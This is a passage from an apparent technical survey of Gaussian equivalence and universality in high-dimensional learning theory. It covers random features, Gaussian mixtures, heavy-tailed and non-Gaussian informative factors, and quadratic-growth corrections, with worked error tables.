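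x ≈ c₀1 + c₁Fa + c₂z

where 1 is a vector of ones and z has p independent standard normal entries, drawn anew for each input.

The replacement makes the nonlinear model a linear classifier on noisy linear measurements of a. Given F, the features have covariance c₁²FF′ + c₂²I and covariance c₁Fw\* with the teacher's score, and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the spectrum of FF′. The fixed-point equations then determine the trained classifier. If the score has no constant offset, its test error is θ/π, where

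cos θ = c₁ w\*′F′w / √(c₁²|F′w|² + c₂²|w|²)

The nonlinearity enters only through c₁ and c₂. For the averaging classifier, the limit can be worked out by hand. With ReLU features, the constant 0.40 subtracted from each, and n = 3d, it gives:

| p/d | Test error | Test error without the remainder (c₂ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.0% | 30.6% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 25.2% |
| 10 | 22.8% | 21.9% |
| No limit | 19.9% | 19.9% |

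Extra features average out the noise from the remainder and the randomness of F, and the error falls toward that of averaging the raw inputs directly, but no lower, because the equivalent features contain no nonlinear information about a. At this growth rate, a random-feature classifier can learn only the linear part of any labelling rule. If n and p grow like d² instead, quadratic terms start to matter, and Wen and colleagues show that the plain Gaussian replacement can fail.

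Hu and Lu compared the nonlinear and Gaussian models in simulations with d = 200 and n = 600, averaged over 100 trials. They used ReLU features for regression and tanh features with logistic loss for classification. In both cases, the two models had nearly the same training error and nearly the same test error over a range of p.

### What the theorems prove and what they assume

For random features, Hu and Lu prove all four premises, including that the largest trained weight exceeds a typical one by at most a power of log p. Their proof requires a smooth convex loss, a strongly convex penalty and a smooth odd activation. These conditions exclude the hinge loss, unpenalised training and ReLU, so their ReLU result is only experimental.

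Goldt and colleagues prove that the student's and teacher's scores are jointly normal for given weights. Their conditions on F allow trained matrices and small groups of strongly correlated features, whereas Hu and Lu need all rows of F to be nearly orthogonal. Goldt and colleagues also show why ReLU is harder to handle than an odd activation. All ReLU features tend to be larger when the raw input has a larger norm, so they share a small quadratic component. This makes the condition for normality stricter for weights that align with the all-ones vector.

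Goldt and colleagues conjecture that the equivalence holds for trained weights and for features from deep generative networks. They tested this on images from generators trained on the CIFAR data sets, with labels from a teacher applied to the generator's hidden input. Formulas that use only the covariances of the images and hidden inputs matched the simulated test errors.

Saeed and Montanari assume in their main theorems that training is restricted to a domain of Gaussianity, then prove that this restriction makes no difference for some problems. In one such problem, there are more features than samples, so many weight vectors produce the same training scores. The shortest of these vectors spreads its weight across many entries. Therefore, if some bounded vector minimises the unpenalised training loss, so does one with no large entries.

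The results also cover neural tangent features, which describe how a two-layer network's output responds to small changes in its first-layer weights. A network with 30 inputs and 30 hidden units has 900 such features, but the 30 inputs determine them all, so the feature vectors lie on a 30-dimensional surface. Gaussian vectors with the same covariance can spread through far more dimensions. The two kinds of features still give the same limiting errors, provided that the student's and teacher's weights are suitably spread out and the activation meets some technical conditions.

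Yaakoubi and colleagues argue that the assumption about trained weights is far stronger than it looks, since it effectively requires the test score to be normal. Saeed and Montanari's theorem is still not circular, because the assumption concerns fresh inputs, while the conclusion concerns a training loss computed from scores that are not normal. But the criticism is a fair warning to users of the theorem, because most of the ways it could fail on real data are failures of this assumption.

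### Mixtures and random labels

Dandi, Stephan and colleagues (2023) prove the conditional version in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models*. The label may depend on the class in any way, so it need not come from a linear teacher. They mainly assume that, within each class, the score is nearly normal for every weight vector in the allowed set. Under this assumption, they adapt Saeed and Montanari's continuous path to show that training and test errors depend only on the class means and covariances.

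The Gaussian assumption has been proved for random features of a Gaussian mixture. A class mean shifts the input of each hidden unit by a small constant, so each class in effect has its own slightly shifted activation functions. After passing through the random layer, the mixture still behaves like a Gaussian mixture with the same finite number of classes, whereas approximating the full distribution of the features by Gaussian clouds could take an ever-growing number of them.

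| Work | Setting | Normal scores | Trained weights spread out | Replacement of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldt and colleagues | One-layer features | Proof for given weights | Conjecture | Conjecture |
| Hu and Lu | Random features, convex loss | Proof | Proof | Proof by swapping |
| Saeed and Montanari | One population, general loss | Assumption, with proofs for several feature types | Assumption, with proofs in special cases | Proof by a continuous path |
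| Dandi and colleagues | Mixtures | Assumption, with a proof for random features | Assumption | Proof by a continuous path |

Dandi and colleagues also tested a case that their theorem does not cover. They trained a conditional generative network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten categories, and passed its outputs through 1,176 random tanh features. The task was to tell odd-numbered categories from even-numbered ones. A mixture of ten Gaussians with matching means and covariances closely reproduced the training and test errors of both logistic and ridge regression. The mixture has one component per clothing category rather than one per label, so the classes in "conditional on the class" can be finer than the labels the classifier has to learn.

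According to Mai and Liao, Gerace and colleagues proved that when the labels are coin flips, the training loss on a Gaussian mixture has the same limit as on a single Gaussian. A likely reason is that weights fitted to random labels have no systematic alignment with the class means, so the clusters do not show up in the scores. Cover's threshold for random labels is the same for any inputs in general position, Gaussian or not. Mai and Liao also report that Pesce and colleagues found that a single Gaussian suffices when the labels come from a teacher uncorrelated with the cluster means and all clusters share a covariance.

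### Concentration instead of a central limit theorem

Couillet, Louart, Seddik and others used random matrix theory instead. They assume a concentration condition, which Cherkaoui and colleagues also use for ensembles. Yaakoubi and colleagues state this condition as a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of any smooth function φ(x) by a constant times E|∇φ(x)|².

Standard normal vectors satisfy this inequality with constant 1. If x = Φ(z), where z is standard normal and Φ stretches distances by a factor of at most L, then the chain rule gives the same inequality for x with constant L², so the condition covers the outputs of generative networks. But the constant must not grow with the dimension, and a bound computed from the weights of a deep network can be very large.

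Seddik and colleagues used concentration to show that Gram matrices (the matrices of inner products between examples) of generated images behave like those of a Gaussian mixture. The mixture can therefore replace the images when computing quantities that depend on the data through such matrices, like the weights of a least-squares classifier. Goldt and colleagues' theorem instead establishes that scores are normally distributed for given weights, and neither result implies the other.

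### Dependent examples and data augmentation

All these results assume independent training examples. Repeated measurements of one patient violate this assumption, as does data augmentation, which adds altered copies of each example to the training set. *Universality of High-Dimensional Logistic Regression and a Novel CGMT under Dependence* (Mallory, Huang and Austern, 2025) extends Gaussian equivalence to dependent examples for logistic regression with a ridge penalty. It covers examples that come in independent blocks of fixed size, examples that depend only on neighbours within a fixed distance and, in some special cases, examples whose dependence fades with distance.

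The Gaussian replacement must now match the covariances between examples as well as between features. All the scores within a block must be jointly normal, which is a stronger condition than each score being normal. Like Saeed and Montanari, Mallory and colleagues restrict the weights to a spread-out set, and this restriction needs a separate justification for each problem.

Examples that are dependent but uncorrelated can be treated as independent. Flipping the sign of every feature at random, for instance, gives a second input with the same absolute values as the first but zero covariance with it. If the teacher labels each input separately, the pair is as useful as two independent examples. For correlated examples, Mallory and colleagues prove a new min-max theorem that allows correlation across both examples and features, provided the dependence has a low-rank structure.

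Augmented copies differ from such pairs because they inherit the label of the original. Suppose that only 50 features carry signal in the running example with n = p = 500, and that we train the averaging classifier on ten copies of each example instead of the original. Each copy keeps the label, but we flip the signs of some of the uninformative features at random. Averaging the copies cuts the noise variance tenfold in the flipped features but not in the others, where the noise is the same in every copy.

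| Training set | Test error |
|---|---|
| 500 examples | 10.6% |
| Ten copies of each, flipping 50 of the 450 uninformative features | 10.3% |
| Ten copies of each, flipping all 450 | 7.5% |
| 5,000 independent examples | 7.1% |

Mallory and colleagues find the same pattern for logistic regression. They study augmentation by sign flips when the teacher uses few features, and by random permutations when some features are interchangeable. Augmentation lowers the test error substantially if one knows the full structure, but can have a negligible effect if one knows only part of it.

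## When informative directions are not Gaussian

Gaussian formulas work for non-Gaussian features when the trained score is a sum of many small contributions. But training gives more weight to features that predict the label. If a few of them dominate the score, its distribution keeps the shape of theirs, and formulas that assume a normal score can give the wrong error.

### Three claims called universality

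Yaakoubi and colleagues name the three meanings of universality: performance universality (equal errors), score universality (a normally distributed test score) and minimizer universality (normally distributed trained weights).

The score can be non-normal even when the weights are normal, because a weight that hardly varies between training sets adds a term to the score whose distribution has nearly the same shape as that of its feature.

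Replacing the features with Gaussian ones of the same mean and covariance can also leave the test error unchanged when the score is not normal, as an experiment by Yaakoubi and colleagues shows. They fit a regression on 30 independent features, each with a two-peaked distribution, using 50 training examples and labels from a noisy linear teacher. The loss mixes squared and absolute error, (1 − κ)(t − y)² + κ|t − y|, where t is the score and y the label. At κ = 0, the replacement gives the same test error, although the histogram of scores is clearly not normal. At κ > 0, it predicts the wrong error.

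The agreement at κ = 0 occurs because training with squared loss uses only the means and covariances of the data, and the mean squared error on test data also depends only on these. The second reason does not apply to classification error, which is the probability that the score falls on the wrong side of zero and so depends on the score's whole distribution.

### One feature with a random sign

The discrepancy can be large even in a simple example. Let the classes be balanced, and let the first feature equal y√2 plus a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The other features are standard normal noise. The covariance within each class is the identity and |μ| = √2, so the matching Gaussian mixture has a best possible error of Φ(−√2), or 7.9%. The best possible error on the actual data is zero, because y times the first feature is always either 2.41 or 0.41.

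The averaging classifier gives the first feature a weight close to √2, and the squares of the other weights add up to p/n. The signed score is therefore 2 + √2 or 2 − √2, each half of the time, plus normal noise of variance p/n:

test error = ½Φ(−(2 − √2)/√(p/n)) + ½Φ(−(2 + √2)/√(p/n))

The formula for the matching Gaussian mixture is Φ(−2/√(2 + p/n)).

| p/n | True error | Gaussian prediction |
|---|---|---|
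| Unlimited data | 0% | 7.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.5 | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| 1 | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 20.7% |

The weights have the same limiting distribution for both kinds of data, so the difference comes only from the shape of the test score. At p/n = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 and rarely outweighs even the smaller signal of 0.59. At p/n = 1, the noise often outweighs the smaller signal, and the half of the inputs with that signal produce more errors than a normal score would.

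The two error curves cross just above p/n = 0.5, so testing the Gaussian formula only there would show excellent agreement. Agreement at one ratio is therefore weak evidence that the data are effectively Gaussian. A histogram of the test scores would be more informative, since it has two well-separated peaks at p/n = 0.5.

### The linear factor mixture model

Mai and Liao solve a general version of this example for any smooth convex loss with a ridge penalty. In their linear factor mixture model, an input is a combination of p independent factors,

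x = Σₖ (y sₖ + eₖ) vₖ

The vₖ are fixed vectors, and the eₖ are independent noises with symmetric distributions and variance 1. A fixed number J of factors are informative, with signal sₖ > 0. The rest have sₖ = 0 and contribute only noise. The class means are ±μ with μ = Σₖ sₖvₖ, and both classes have covariance Σ = Σₖ vₖvₖ′. If every eₖ is normal, the model is the usual Gaussian mixture. The theorem requires bounded fourth moments and informative directions orthogonal to the noise directions.

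Let j run over the informative factors. The signed test score then behaves like

r = m + Σⱼ ψⱼeⱼ + σε

where ε is standard normal. The uninformative factors have merged into the normal term σε because the classifier gives each of them only a small weight. The informative ones keep their own distributions.

The fixed-point system for logistic regression and other convex losses needs one extra unknown ωⱼ per informative factor. The definitions of h, η, γ, θ, δ and Q̃ do not change, except that the expectations now use the new r. The other equations are

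- ωⱼ = E[h(r)eⱼ] + θψⱼ
- ξ = ημ + Σⱼ ωⱼvⱼ
- m = μ′Q̃ξ and ψⱼ = vⱼ′Q̃ξ
- σ² = (γ²/n) tr(ΣQ̃ΣQ̃)

The trained weights behave like Q̃(ξ + γΣ^(1/2)z/√n), with z standard normal. In the Gaussian theory, the signal part of this expression was ημ.

If eⱼ is normal, Stein's lemma gives E[h(r)eⱼ] = −θψⱼ, so ωⱼ is zero. A nonzero ωⱼ measures how the loss responds to the non-normal shape of factor j. With several informative factors, these terms can also rotate the average weight vector away from the direction it would have if the factors were Gaussian.

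The distributions of the uninformative factors do not appear in the system. Mai and Liao conclude that the training and test errors match those of the equivalent Gaussian mixture if and only if the noise in every informative factor is normal. This condition concerns only the data, so one can check it before training, unlike the assumption of a normal score that Dandi and colleagues make for general mixtures.

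The "if" half of the result holds, but the "only if" half needs a qualification. Mai and Liao's proof shows that the score is not normal when an informative factor is not normal. It does not rule out coincidences like the crossing in the table above.

Their simulations with p = 200 closely match the theory. With n = 600 and one informative factor of signal √2, they compare the scores of a million new inputs with the predicted density. The scores are normal when the informative factor has normal noise and the other 199 have uniform noise. When the informative factor has uniform noise and the others have normal noise, that one factor makes the scores visibly non-normal.

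### Why squared loss stops being optimal

Squared loss is a partial exception. Its h is linear in r, so E[h(r)eⱼ] equals −θψⱼ for any noise with variance 1, and every ωⱼ is zero. Training on the original data and training on the equivalent Gaussian mixture therefore give classifiers with the same limiting error on any given test set, as noted for shifted test data. Mai and Liao call this universality of the classifier and distinguish it from universality of its error on data like its training data. In the random-sign example, averaging gives a universal classifier whose error on such data is not universal.

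Mai and Liao show the difference in simulations with p = 200 and a random-sign factor. They train one classifier on the actual data and one on Gaussian data, then apply both to the same new inputs from the actual distribution. The two score histograms are indistinguishable with squared loss and n = 100, but very different with n = 600 and squared hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − u)² for a signed score u.

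The exception sounds like an advantage, but it means that squared loss cannot exploit the shape of an informative factor. The proof that squared loss is optimal for Gaussian mixtures relied on the inequality γ² ≥ η² + θ²q, which Stein's lemma gives when r is normal. In the factor model, it becomes

γ² ≥ η² + θ²σ² + Σⱼ (θψⱼ − ωⱼ)²

Squared loss still attains equality, but with ωⱼ = 0. A loss with a positive ωⱼ can do better because it has a stronger signal ξ and a smaller lower bound on γ², which determines the noise in the weights.

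In Mai and Liao's simulations with n = 800 and two informative factors, logistic loss did no better than squared loss on Gaussian data when each used its best penalty. After they replaced the stronger factor's noise with a random sign, logistic loss gave higher accuracy than squared loss.

The maximum-margin classifier shows how large the advantage can be, although Mai and Liao's theorem does not cover it. In the random-sign example, the first feature alone separates the classes with a margin of 0.41, and about n/2 training examples lie exactly on that margin. To increase the margin, the classifier would have to use the noise features to raise the scores of all these examples at once, which is impossible when p is below n/4, by Cover's result for random labels. The maximum-margin classifier then uses only the first feature and makes no errors. At p/n = 0.1, least squares without a penalty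 has an error of 7.8%. Adding a penalty cannot bring this below 1.6%, which is the error of averaging. The matching Gaussian mixture is not separable at that ratio.

Nobody yet has a general method for finding the best loss on such data. Mai and Liao ask whether the best loss depends on p/n, as it does in linear regression.

### Heavy tails and random scales

The factor model assumes that the noise in an input comes from many independent sources. A different kind of departure multiplies all of that noise by a single random number. Suppose

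x = yμ + √Δ z

where z is standard normal and each input has its own random Δ > 0, with mean 1. The covariance is still the identity. Given Δ, the score is normal with variance Δ|w|², so overall it is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances. Adding more features does not make it normal, because they all share the same Δ. Unlike an informative factor, a random scale affects the score in every direction.

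Statisticians first worked out the consequences for regression. In *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators* (2013), El Karoui proves limiting formulas for robust regression with a ridge penalty when the features are independent but not necessarily normal. *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (2016) summarises related results for unpenalised regression in which a random scale multiplies each input. According to Mai and Liao, El Karoui later showed that the error of ridge-penalised regression depends on the distribution of the scale but not on the distribution of the individual features.

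In *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions*, Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2023) study classification with any convex loss. They derive their equations with the replica method, and the predictions agree well with simulations that use 1,000 features. In their main example, Δ has an inverse-gamma distribution, which gives the features power-law tails. A shape parameter a controls how heavy the tails are, and the model approaches the Gaussian mixture as a grows.

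Surprisingly, the heavy-tailed classes have lower test errors than Gaussian ones with the same covariance. For a = 2, the score noise follows a rescaled t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, so the errors of the averaging classifier are easy to work out. With |μ| = 1.5, they are:

| p/n | Gaussian features | Heavy-tailed features, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited data | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 8.7% | 6.4% |
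| 1 | 10.6% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 18.4% | 13.6% |

Adomaityte and colleagues explain that a few very distant inputs account for much of the variance, so the typical input lies closer to its class mean. Whether this lowers the error depends on how much the classes overlap. With |μ| = 3, errors come mainly from the tails, and a = 2 raises the best possible error from 0.13% to 0.66%. Adomaityte and colleagues also mix Gaussian classes with noise of infinite variance, and the purely Gaussian classes have the lowest error.

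The random scale also changes the best ridge penalty. The best penalty is infinite for balanced isotropic Gaussian classes, but Adomaityte and colleagues find that for a = 2 with squared loss, it is finite and depends on n/p. In their equations, the proximal map for an example uses δΔ in place of δ, so a finite penalty gives noisier examples less weight. This weighting disappears when the penalty is infinite, because δ vanishes and all examples count equally.

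When p is large, |x|²/p is close to Δ, so one can also use it to downweight the noisy examples directly. Weighting each example in the average by 1/Δ divides the effective p/n by the mean of 1/Δ, which is 2 for a = 2. At p/n = 1, this lowers the error from 7.6% to 6.4%. For Gaussian features with p = 500, |x|²/p varies by only about 6% between inputs, so a much larger spread suggests a random scale or strongly correlated features.

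Heavy tails make the training data separable at a lower p/n. For |μ| = 1.5, Adomaityte and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of about 0.100 when a = 2, compared with 0.130 in the Gaussian case. As the classes become very wide, the threshold approaches Cover's value of 1/2 for every tail shape.

### Replacing several clusters by one Gaussian

Real data often contain clusters that do not coincide with the labels. Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) show in *Are Gaussian data all you need?* that a single Gaussian can replace such a mixture when a linear teacher supplies the labels, the clusters share a covariance, and the teacher is uncorrelated with the cluster means. The separability threshold for unpenalised logistic regression is then also the same for the mixture and the Gaussian.

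The replacement can fail when the teacher correlates with the means. For ridge regression on two clusters centered at ±μ, each with identity covariance, Pesce and colleagues derive an exact correction that grows with the square of that correlation. In one of their simulated settings, with 1.2 samples per feature, their formula gives a test error 11% lower than for a single Gaussian with identity covariance if μ and the teacher are the same unit vector and the labels have no noise. When n exceeds p, the correction vanishes as the penalty goes to zero.

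That comparison overstates the problem for regression, because the single Gaussian has the covariance of one cluster rather than that of the whole mixture. A Gaussian with covariance I + μμ′ gives exactly the same regression error as the mixture for any teacher.

In classification, matching the covariance of the inputs is not enough to predict the test error. If a noiseless teacher points along μ in the running example, 13.6% of inputs lie within 0.5 of its boundary, compared with 21.8% for a single Gaussian with the same overall covariance. The labels are therefore easier to learn than they would be with that Gaussian.

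The replacement can also fail when the clusters have very different covariances. If the covariances are scalar multiples of one another, this is the random-scale model where Δ takes finitely many values.

Training loss is a poor way to detect any of these failures because it can stay the same when a change in the feature distribution alters the test error. For unpenalised linear regression with p below n, Pesce and colleagues find that the average squared training error is the noise variance times 1 − p/n, even when the clusters have different covariances. Adomaityte and colleagues obtain the same factor for random labels and any distribution of Δ, including ones with infinite variance. Least squares removes the part of the label noise that lies in a p-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional space of labels, and this part is a fraction p/n of the noise however the features are distributed.

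### Signal plus Gaussian noise

Yaakoubi and colleagues propose a correction that does not require a factor model. Let w̄ be the average of the trained weights over training sets, let C be their covariance, and let σ² = tr(CΣ), where Σ is the covariance of the features. For a fresh input x,

w′x ≈ w̄′x + σε

with ε standard normal and independent of the input and its label. The error w − w̄ is spread over all p weights, so it contributes many small terms that add up to normal noise. The average w̄ can concentrate on a few features, so w̄′x keeps its actual distribution. The score is normal if and only if w̄′x is. For a classifier without an intercept,

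test error ≈ E Φ(−y w̄′x/σ)

where the expectation is over the actual distribution of inputs and labels. For averaging, w̄ = μ and σ² tends to p/n, which gives back the formula of the random-sign example.

To use this law, one has to compute w̄ and σ from a fixed-point system whose expectations involve w̄′x. Yaakoubi and colleagues show that this does not require the full distribution of the p features if x is the sum of a structured part in a low-dimensional subspace F and independent Gaussian noise with covariance N. Only the projection of the data onto F then needs a non-Gaussian model. With a ridge penalty, w̄ lies in (λI + νN)⁻¹F for some number ν, and this subspace is F itself if the noise is isotropic.

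The derivation in the April 2026 paper has two unproved steps. First, the convex Gaussian min-max theorem requires a Gaussian data matrix, so Yaakoubi and colleagues conjecture a version for other data, in which a fresh input from the actual distribution replaces one of the two Gaussian vectors. Their equations for w̄ and σ depend on that conjecture and on a stable solution. Second, the score law also assumes that the trained weights are asymptotically normal.

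Even so, there is good evidence for the result. In the linear factor mixture model, the equations reduce to those that Mai and Liao proved with a leave-one-out argument.

### What the one-sample surrogate proves

In *An Asymptotic One-Sample Surrogate for Non-Gaussian ERM with General Convex Regularization*, Zhang, Louart and colleagues (2026) prove the score law without either step. Their proof also covers the lasso, whose penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute weights. The earlier analysis required a smooth penalty, so that a quadratic could approximate it. No such approximation works for the lasso, because its penalty has a corner at zero and sets some weights exactly to zero.

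They compare training on n examples with a problem that contains only one random vector. Up to a rescaling of w, this surrogate minimises

ρ(w) + (ν/2) w′Mw + βG′w − c′w

Here ρ is the original penalty, M = E[xx′], and G is a Gaussian vector with covariance M. The second term represents the curvature of the training loss, the third the noise from having a finite sample, and the last the signal. The scalars ν and β and the vector c solve fixed-point equations that use the actual joint distribution of features and labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that these equations have exactly one solution under mild conditions.

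With a ridge penalty, the minimiser is (νM + λI)⁻¹(c − βG), which has the familiar form of a signal plus Gaussian noise. With the lasso and a diagonal M, each weight is

wⱼ = soft(cⱼ − βGⱼ)/(νMⱼⱼ)

where soft(t) moves t towards zero by λ and returns zero if |t| is below λ. Such a weight has a positive probability of being exactly zero, so it is not normal. The score can still have normal noise, because it adds up the errors of many weights. Zhang, Louart and colleagues prove that lasso weights can be non-normal in this way even for Gaussian data. Minimizer universality is therefore not necessary for the score law.

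The proof gradually turns the surrogate, at t = 0, into the real training problem, at t = 1. At stage t, each training example is present with probability t, and the curvature term, the signal term and the variance of the noise term are multiplied by 1 − t. Zhang, Louart and colleagues show that, in the limit, the mean of the weights and the variance σ² stay the same along this path. They also show that, for a given test input, the score is nearly normal over repeated training sets, with an error that vanishes on average over test inputs. The formula for the classification error follows from these results.

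The theorem requires independent training examples and a smooth convex loss with bounded slope, such as logistic loss. This excludes the hinge loss, and squared loss would need additional estimates. The penalty must be either strongly convex (corners are allowed) or the pure lasso. For the lasso, no weighted sum of the features may be too concentrated near zero, the total squared weight must stay bounded, and σ² must not vanish. For logistic lasso, it is enough that each label's probability given x stays above a fixed positive number. The running example does not satisfy this last condition, but the condition is only sufficient.

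This paper and the one by Yaakoubi and colleagues also assume the Poincaré inequality from the previous section, under which a smooth function of the data can vary widely only if its gradient is large. A random scale violates the inequality because it makes the length of x vary by order √p, even though moving x by one unit changes its length by at most one. A random sign violates it too, because a smooth function can take different values at −1 and +1 and be flat at both. Adding a little normal noise to the sign restores the inequality, but Mai and Liao's theorem covers the exact sign, so neither theorem covers every case the other does.

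The theorem does not establish which weights the lasso sets to zero. The surrogate predicted this well in simulations, but matching means and variances is not enough for a proof, because a tiny change can determine whether a weight near the threshold is zero.

Zhang, Louart and colleagues test the error formula on data derived from a table of diamonds. They train logistic lasso with n = 512 and p = 256 to predict whether a stone costs more than $3,000. The predicted errors closely match the measured ones over a range of penalties. A Gaussian mixture with one component per class gives a visibly wrong error curve, and using ten components per class reduces the discrepancy but does not remove it. The data are only partly real, because the researchers smooth the features with Gaussian noise and add pure-noise features. The smoothing helps the data satisfy the Poincaré inequality, so the experiment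 supports the formula but does not show that raw data would meet the formula's conditions.

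## Nonlinear features at other growth rates and features trained on the labels

Gaussian formulas can fail even when the raw inputs are exactly normal, because a nonlinear layer below the classifier can create informative directions that are not Gaussian. In the random-feature model, this happens when n and p grow faster than the input dimension d. It also happens when the layer's weights have been trained on the labels.

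As before, the raw input a has d independent standard normal entries, the features are x = σ(Fa), and the rows of F have length about 1. Let u be a unit vector, and let t = u′a be the input's component along u.

### Why proportional growth leaves only the linear part

Random features look linear when n, p and d grow in proportion, partly because there are too few examples to learn anything else. A linear function of a has d coefficients, and a quadratic one has d(d + 1)/2 more, which is 1,275 for d = 50. A sample proportional to d cannot determine these extra coefficients.

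The features impose the same limit. To see this, take the quadratic term out of the remainder in the earlier expansion of the activation:

σ(s) = c₀ + c₁s + b(s² − 1)/√2 + remainder

For ReLU, the quadratic term accounts for 88% of the variance of the nonlinear part. If fⱼ is the inner product of row j of F with u, then feature j contains the function (t² − 1)/√2 with coefficient b fⱼ². Each fⱼ has size about 1/√d, so the squared coefficients sum to about 3b²p/d² over all the features. As d grows, this sum goes to zero if p is proportional to d and approaches a positive constant if p is proportional to d².

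Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) state in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* that, under proportional growth, the mean squared test error of ridge regression on random features is at least the variance of the target's nonlinear part. For the target sin t, this lower bound is 0.064, out of a total variance of 0.432. The bound also applies to neural tangent features at initialisation and to kernels that depend only on distances or inner products between inputs.

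In classification, the error caused by using a linear score depends on the labelling rule. If the label is the sign of t, a linear score can in principle reach zero error. Suppose instead that the label is −1 when |t| < 1 and +1 otherwise. The label is then uncorrelated with every linear function of a, and by symmetry, training with a convex loss gives a score with no systematic dependence on t. Such a classifier can do no better than always predicting −1, which is wrong for 31.7% of inputs.

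### Quadratic growth and the chi-squared term

Wen and colleagues study the case where n and p both grow like d². Their simplest example uses all the degree-2 polynomials as features: (aᵢ² − 1)/√2 for each i, and aᵢaⱼ for each pair. These are uncorrelated with variance 1. The weights can be arranged as a symmetric d × d matrix B, with the weights on the pairs divided by √2, so that the score becomes

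w′x = (a′Ba − tr B)/√2 = Σₖ bₖ(εₖ² − 1)/√2

where the bₖ are the eigenvalues of B and the εₖ are independent standard normal variables. The score is thus a weighted sum of centred chi-squared variables. Its excess kurtosis is 12 Σ bₖ⁴/(Σ bₖ²)², so it is nearly normal if many small eigenvalues contribute and far from normal if one dominates. No single weight needs to be large for this to happen. If u has equal entries, the matrix uu′ has one eigenvalue of 1 and spreads its weight evenly over all p features.

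Now let the target be (t² − 1)/√2, whose matrix is exactly uu′. Ridge regression gives weights equal to a multiple α of the true ones plus an error whose matrix has only small eigenvalues. The error contributes many small terms that merge into normal noise, so the test score behaves like

α(t² − 1)/√2 + τε

The Gaussian replacement has the same mean and variance but a normal variable in place of the chi-squared term. The difference matters if we use the sign of the score to predict the sign of the target:

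| Noise relative to signal, τ/α | True error | Gaussian prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| 1 | 28.7% | 25.0% |

The chi-squared term is never below −0.71, so the whole slab, which contains 68% of the inputs, lies fairly close to the decision threshold. Moderate noise therefore causes more errors than it would for a normal signal. A little noise causes fewer errors than it would for a normal signal, because fewer inputs lie right at the threshold.

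### When the Gaussian prediction fails

A quadratic target need not have one dominant eigenvalue. If its coefficients are random, the eigenvalues of its matrix are all of order 1/√d, and the target and the score are jointly normal in the limit. Wen and colleagues compare the two kinds of target in simulations with ReLU features, d = 50 and 1,250 examples (n/d² = 0.5). One target is a polynomial in t alone, with quadratic and cubic terms. The other has random quadratic and cubic coefficients of the same total size. The Gaussian prediction is the same for both.

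| Training loss | Test loss | Target depends on one direction | Random polynomial target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Squared | Correct | Correct |
| Squared | Error rate | Wrong | Correct |
| Hinge | Squared | Wrong | Correct |
| Hinge | Error rate | Wrong | Correct |

At quadratic growth, the Gaussian prediction fails when the target depends on a few fixed directions of the input and either the training loss or the test loss is not squared. A linear trend in the target does not cause the failure, because the polynomial in t has no linear term. Squared loss is an exception for the same reason as in the factor model, namely that it uses only means and covariances. According to Wen and colleagues, this is why Gaussian equivalence for ridge regression with squared test error extends to general polynomial growth rates.

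Many classification models do not meet this condition. In logistic regression with a linear teacher, for example, the target depends on one direction, and neither the training loss nor the test loss is the squared loss.

### Conditioning on the signal direction

The repair is to keep t as it is and replace only the rest of the input by Gaussian noise. With one signal direction, feature j becomes

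xⱼ = c₀ + c₁fⱼt + b fⱼ²(t² − 1)/√2 + Gaussian term

where the Gaussian terms are correlated across features but independent of t. This is the conditional Gaussian model for random features. Compared with the plain replacement, it restores one chi-squared variable. With s signal directions it restores s(s + 1)/2 non-Gaussian variables, one for each degree-2 polynomial in those directions. That number stays fixed as d grows, so the min-max theorem still handles the high-dimensional part, and the limiting errors again come from a problem in a few scalars. Growth like d³ or faster requires conditioning on higher-degree terms too, which Wen and colleagues leave to a companion paper.

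The training and test errors of the two models agree in the limit. The proof swaps examples in two rounds. The first round replaces all terms of degree 3 and above, and the second replaces the quadratic terms that involve any direction other than the signal directions. The central limit theorem needed for the proof comes from the fourth moment theorem: if a polynomial of fixed degree in Gaussian variables has mean 0 and variance 1, it tends to a normal distribution exactly when its fourth moment tends to 3.

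The theorems cover fewer cases than the simulations. They require a polynomial activation whose linear coefficient slowly shrinks as d grows, a smooth convex training loss and, for classification, labels that are never certain. ReLU features and the hinge loss, both used in the four-way comparison, don't meet these conditions, but the conditional model still predicts their errors well.

The conditional model also predicts the separability threshold correctly. With d = 50 and 1,125 examples, Wen and colleagues recorded how often random features could fit every label over a range of widths and noise levels. The observed transition follows the conditional model's curve and departs from the plain Gaussian model's curve. Another simulation uses labels from the slab rule, with d = 30 and 2,250 examples. The trained classifier's curved boundary approximates the slab's two parallel planes, which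 no random-feature classifier can do at proportional growth.

### One gradient step on the first layer

Growth like d² requires a lot of data, but a network that trains its first layer can learn some nonlinear functions with a number of examples proportional to d.

Ba and colleagues analyse the smallest version of such training. Start with a random first layer F and random second-layer weights w⁰. Take one gradient step on F with squared loss, using n₀ examples, then freeze F and fit new second-layer weights by ridge regression on fresh examples. At the start the network's output is close to zero, so the residual on example i is about yᵢ. The gradient for row j is therefore about the average of yᵢ w⁰ⱼ σ′(·) aᵢ, and σ′ averages c₁ by Stein's lemma. Hence

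new F ≈ F + ηc₁ w⁰β̂′, with β̂ = (1/n₀) Σᵢ yᵢaᵢ

where η is the step size. The update has rank one, and β̂ is the averaging classifier applied to the raw inputs. Its angle to the teacher follows from the usual argument. For labels equal to the sign of t, the cosine is 1/√(1 + 1.57 d/n₀), which is 0.62 at n₀ = d and 0.93 at n₀ = 10d. For the slab labels it is zero, because averaging finds only the linear part of the target.

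This direction's effect on the classifier depends on the step size. With small steps, each row of F barely moves, and Ba and colleagues prove that plain Gaussian equivalence still holds after any fixed number of steps. One small step lowers the regression error whenever the target and the activation both have linear parts, but the error stays above the variance of the target's nonlinear part.

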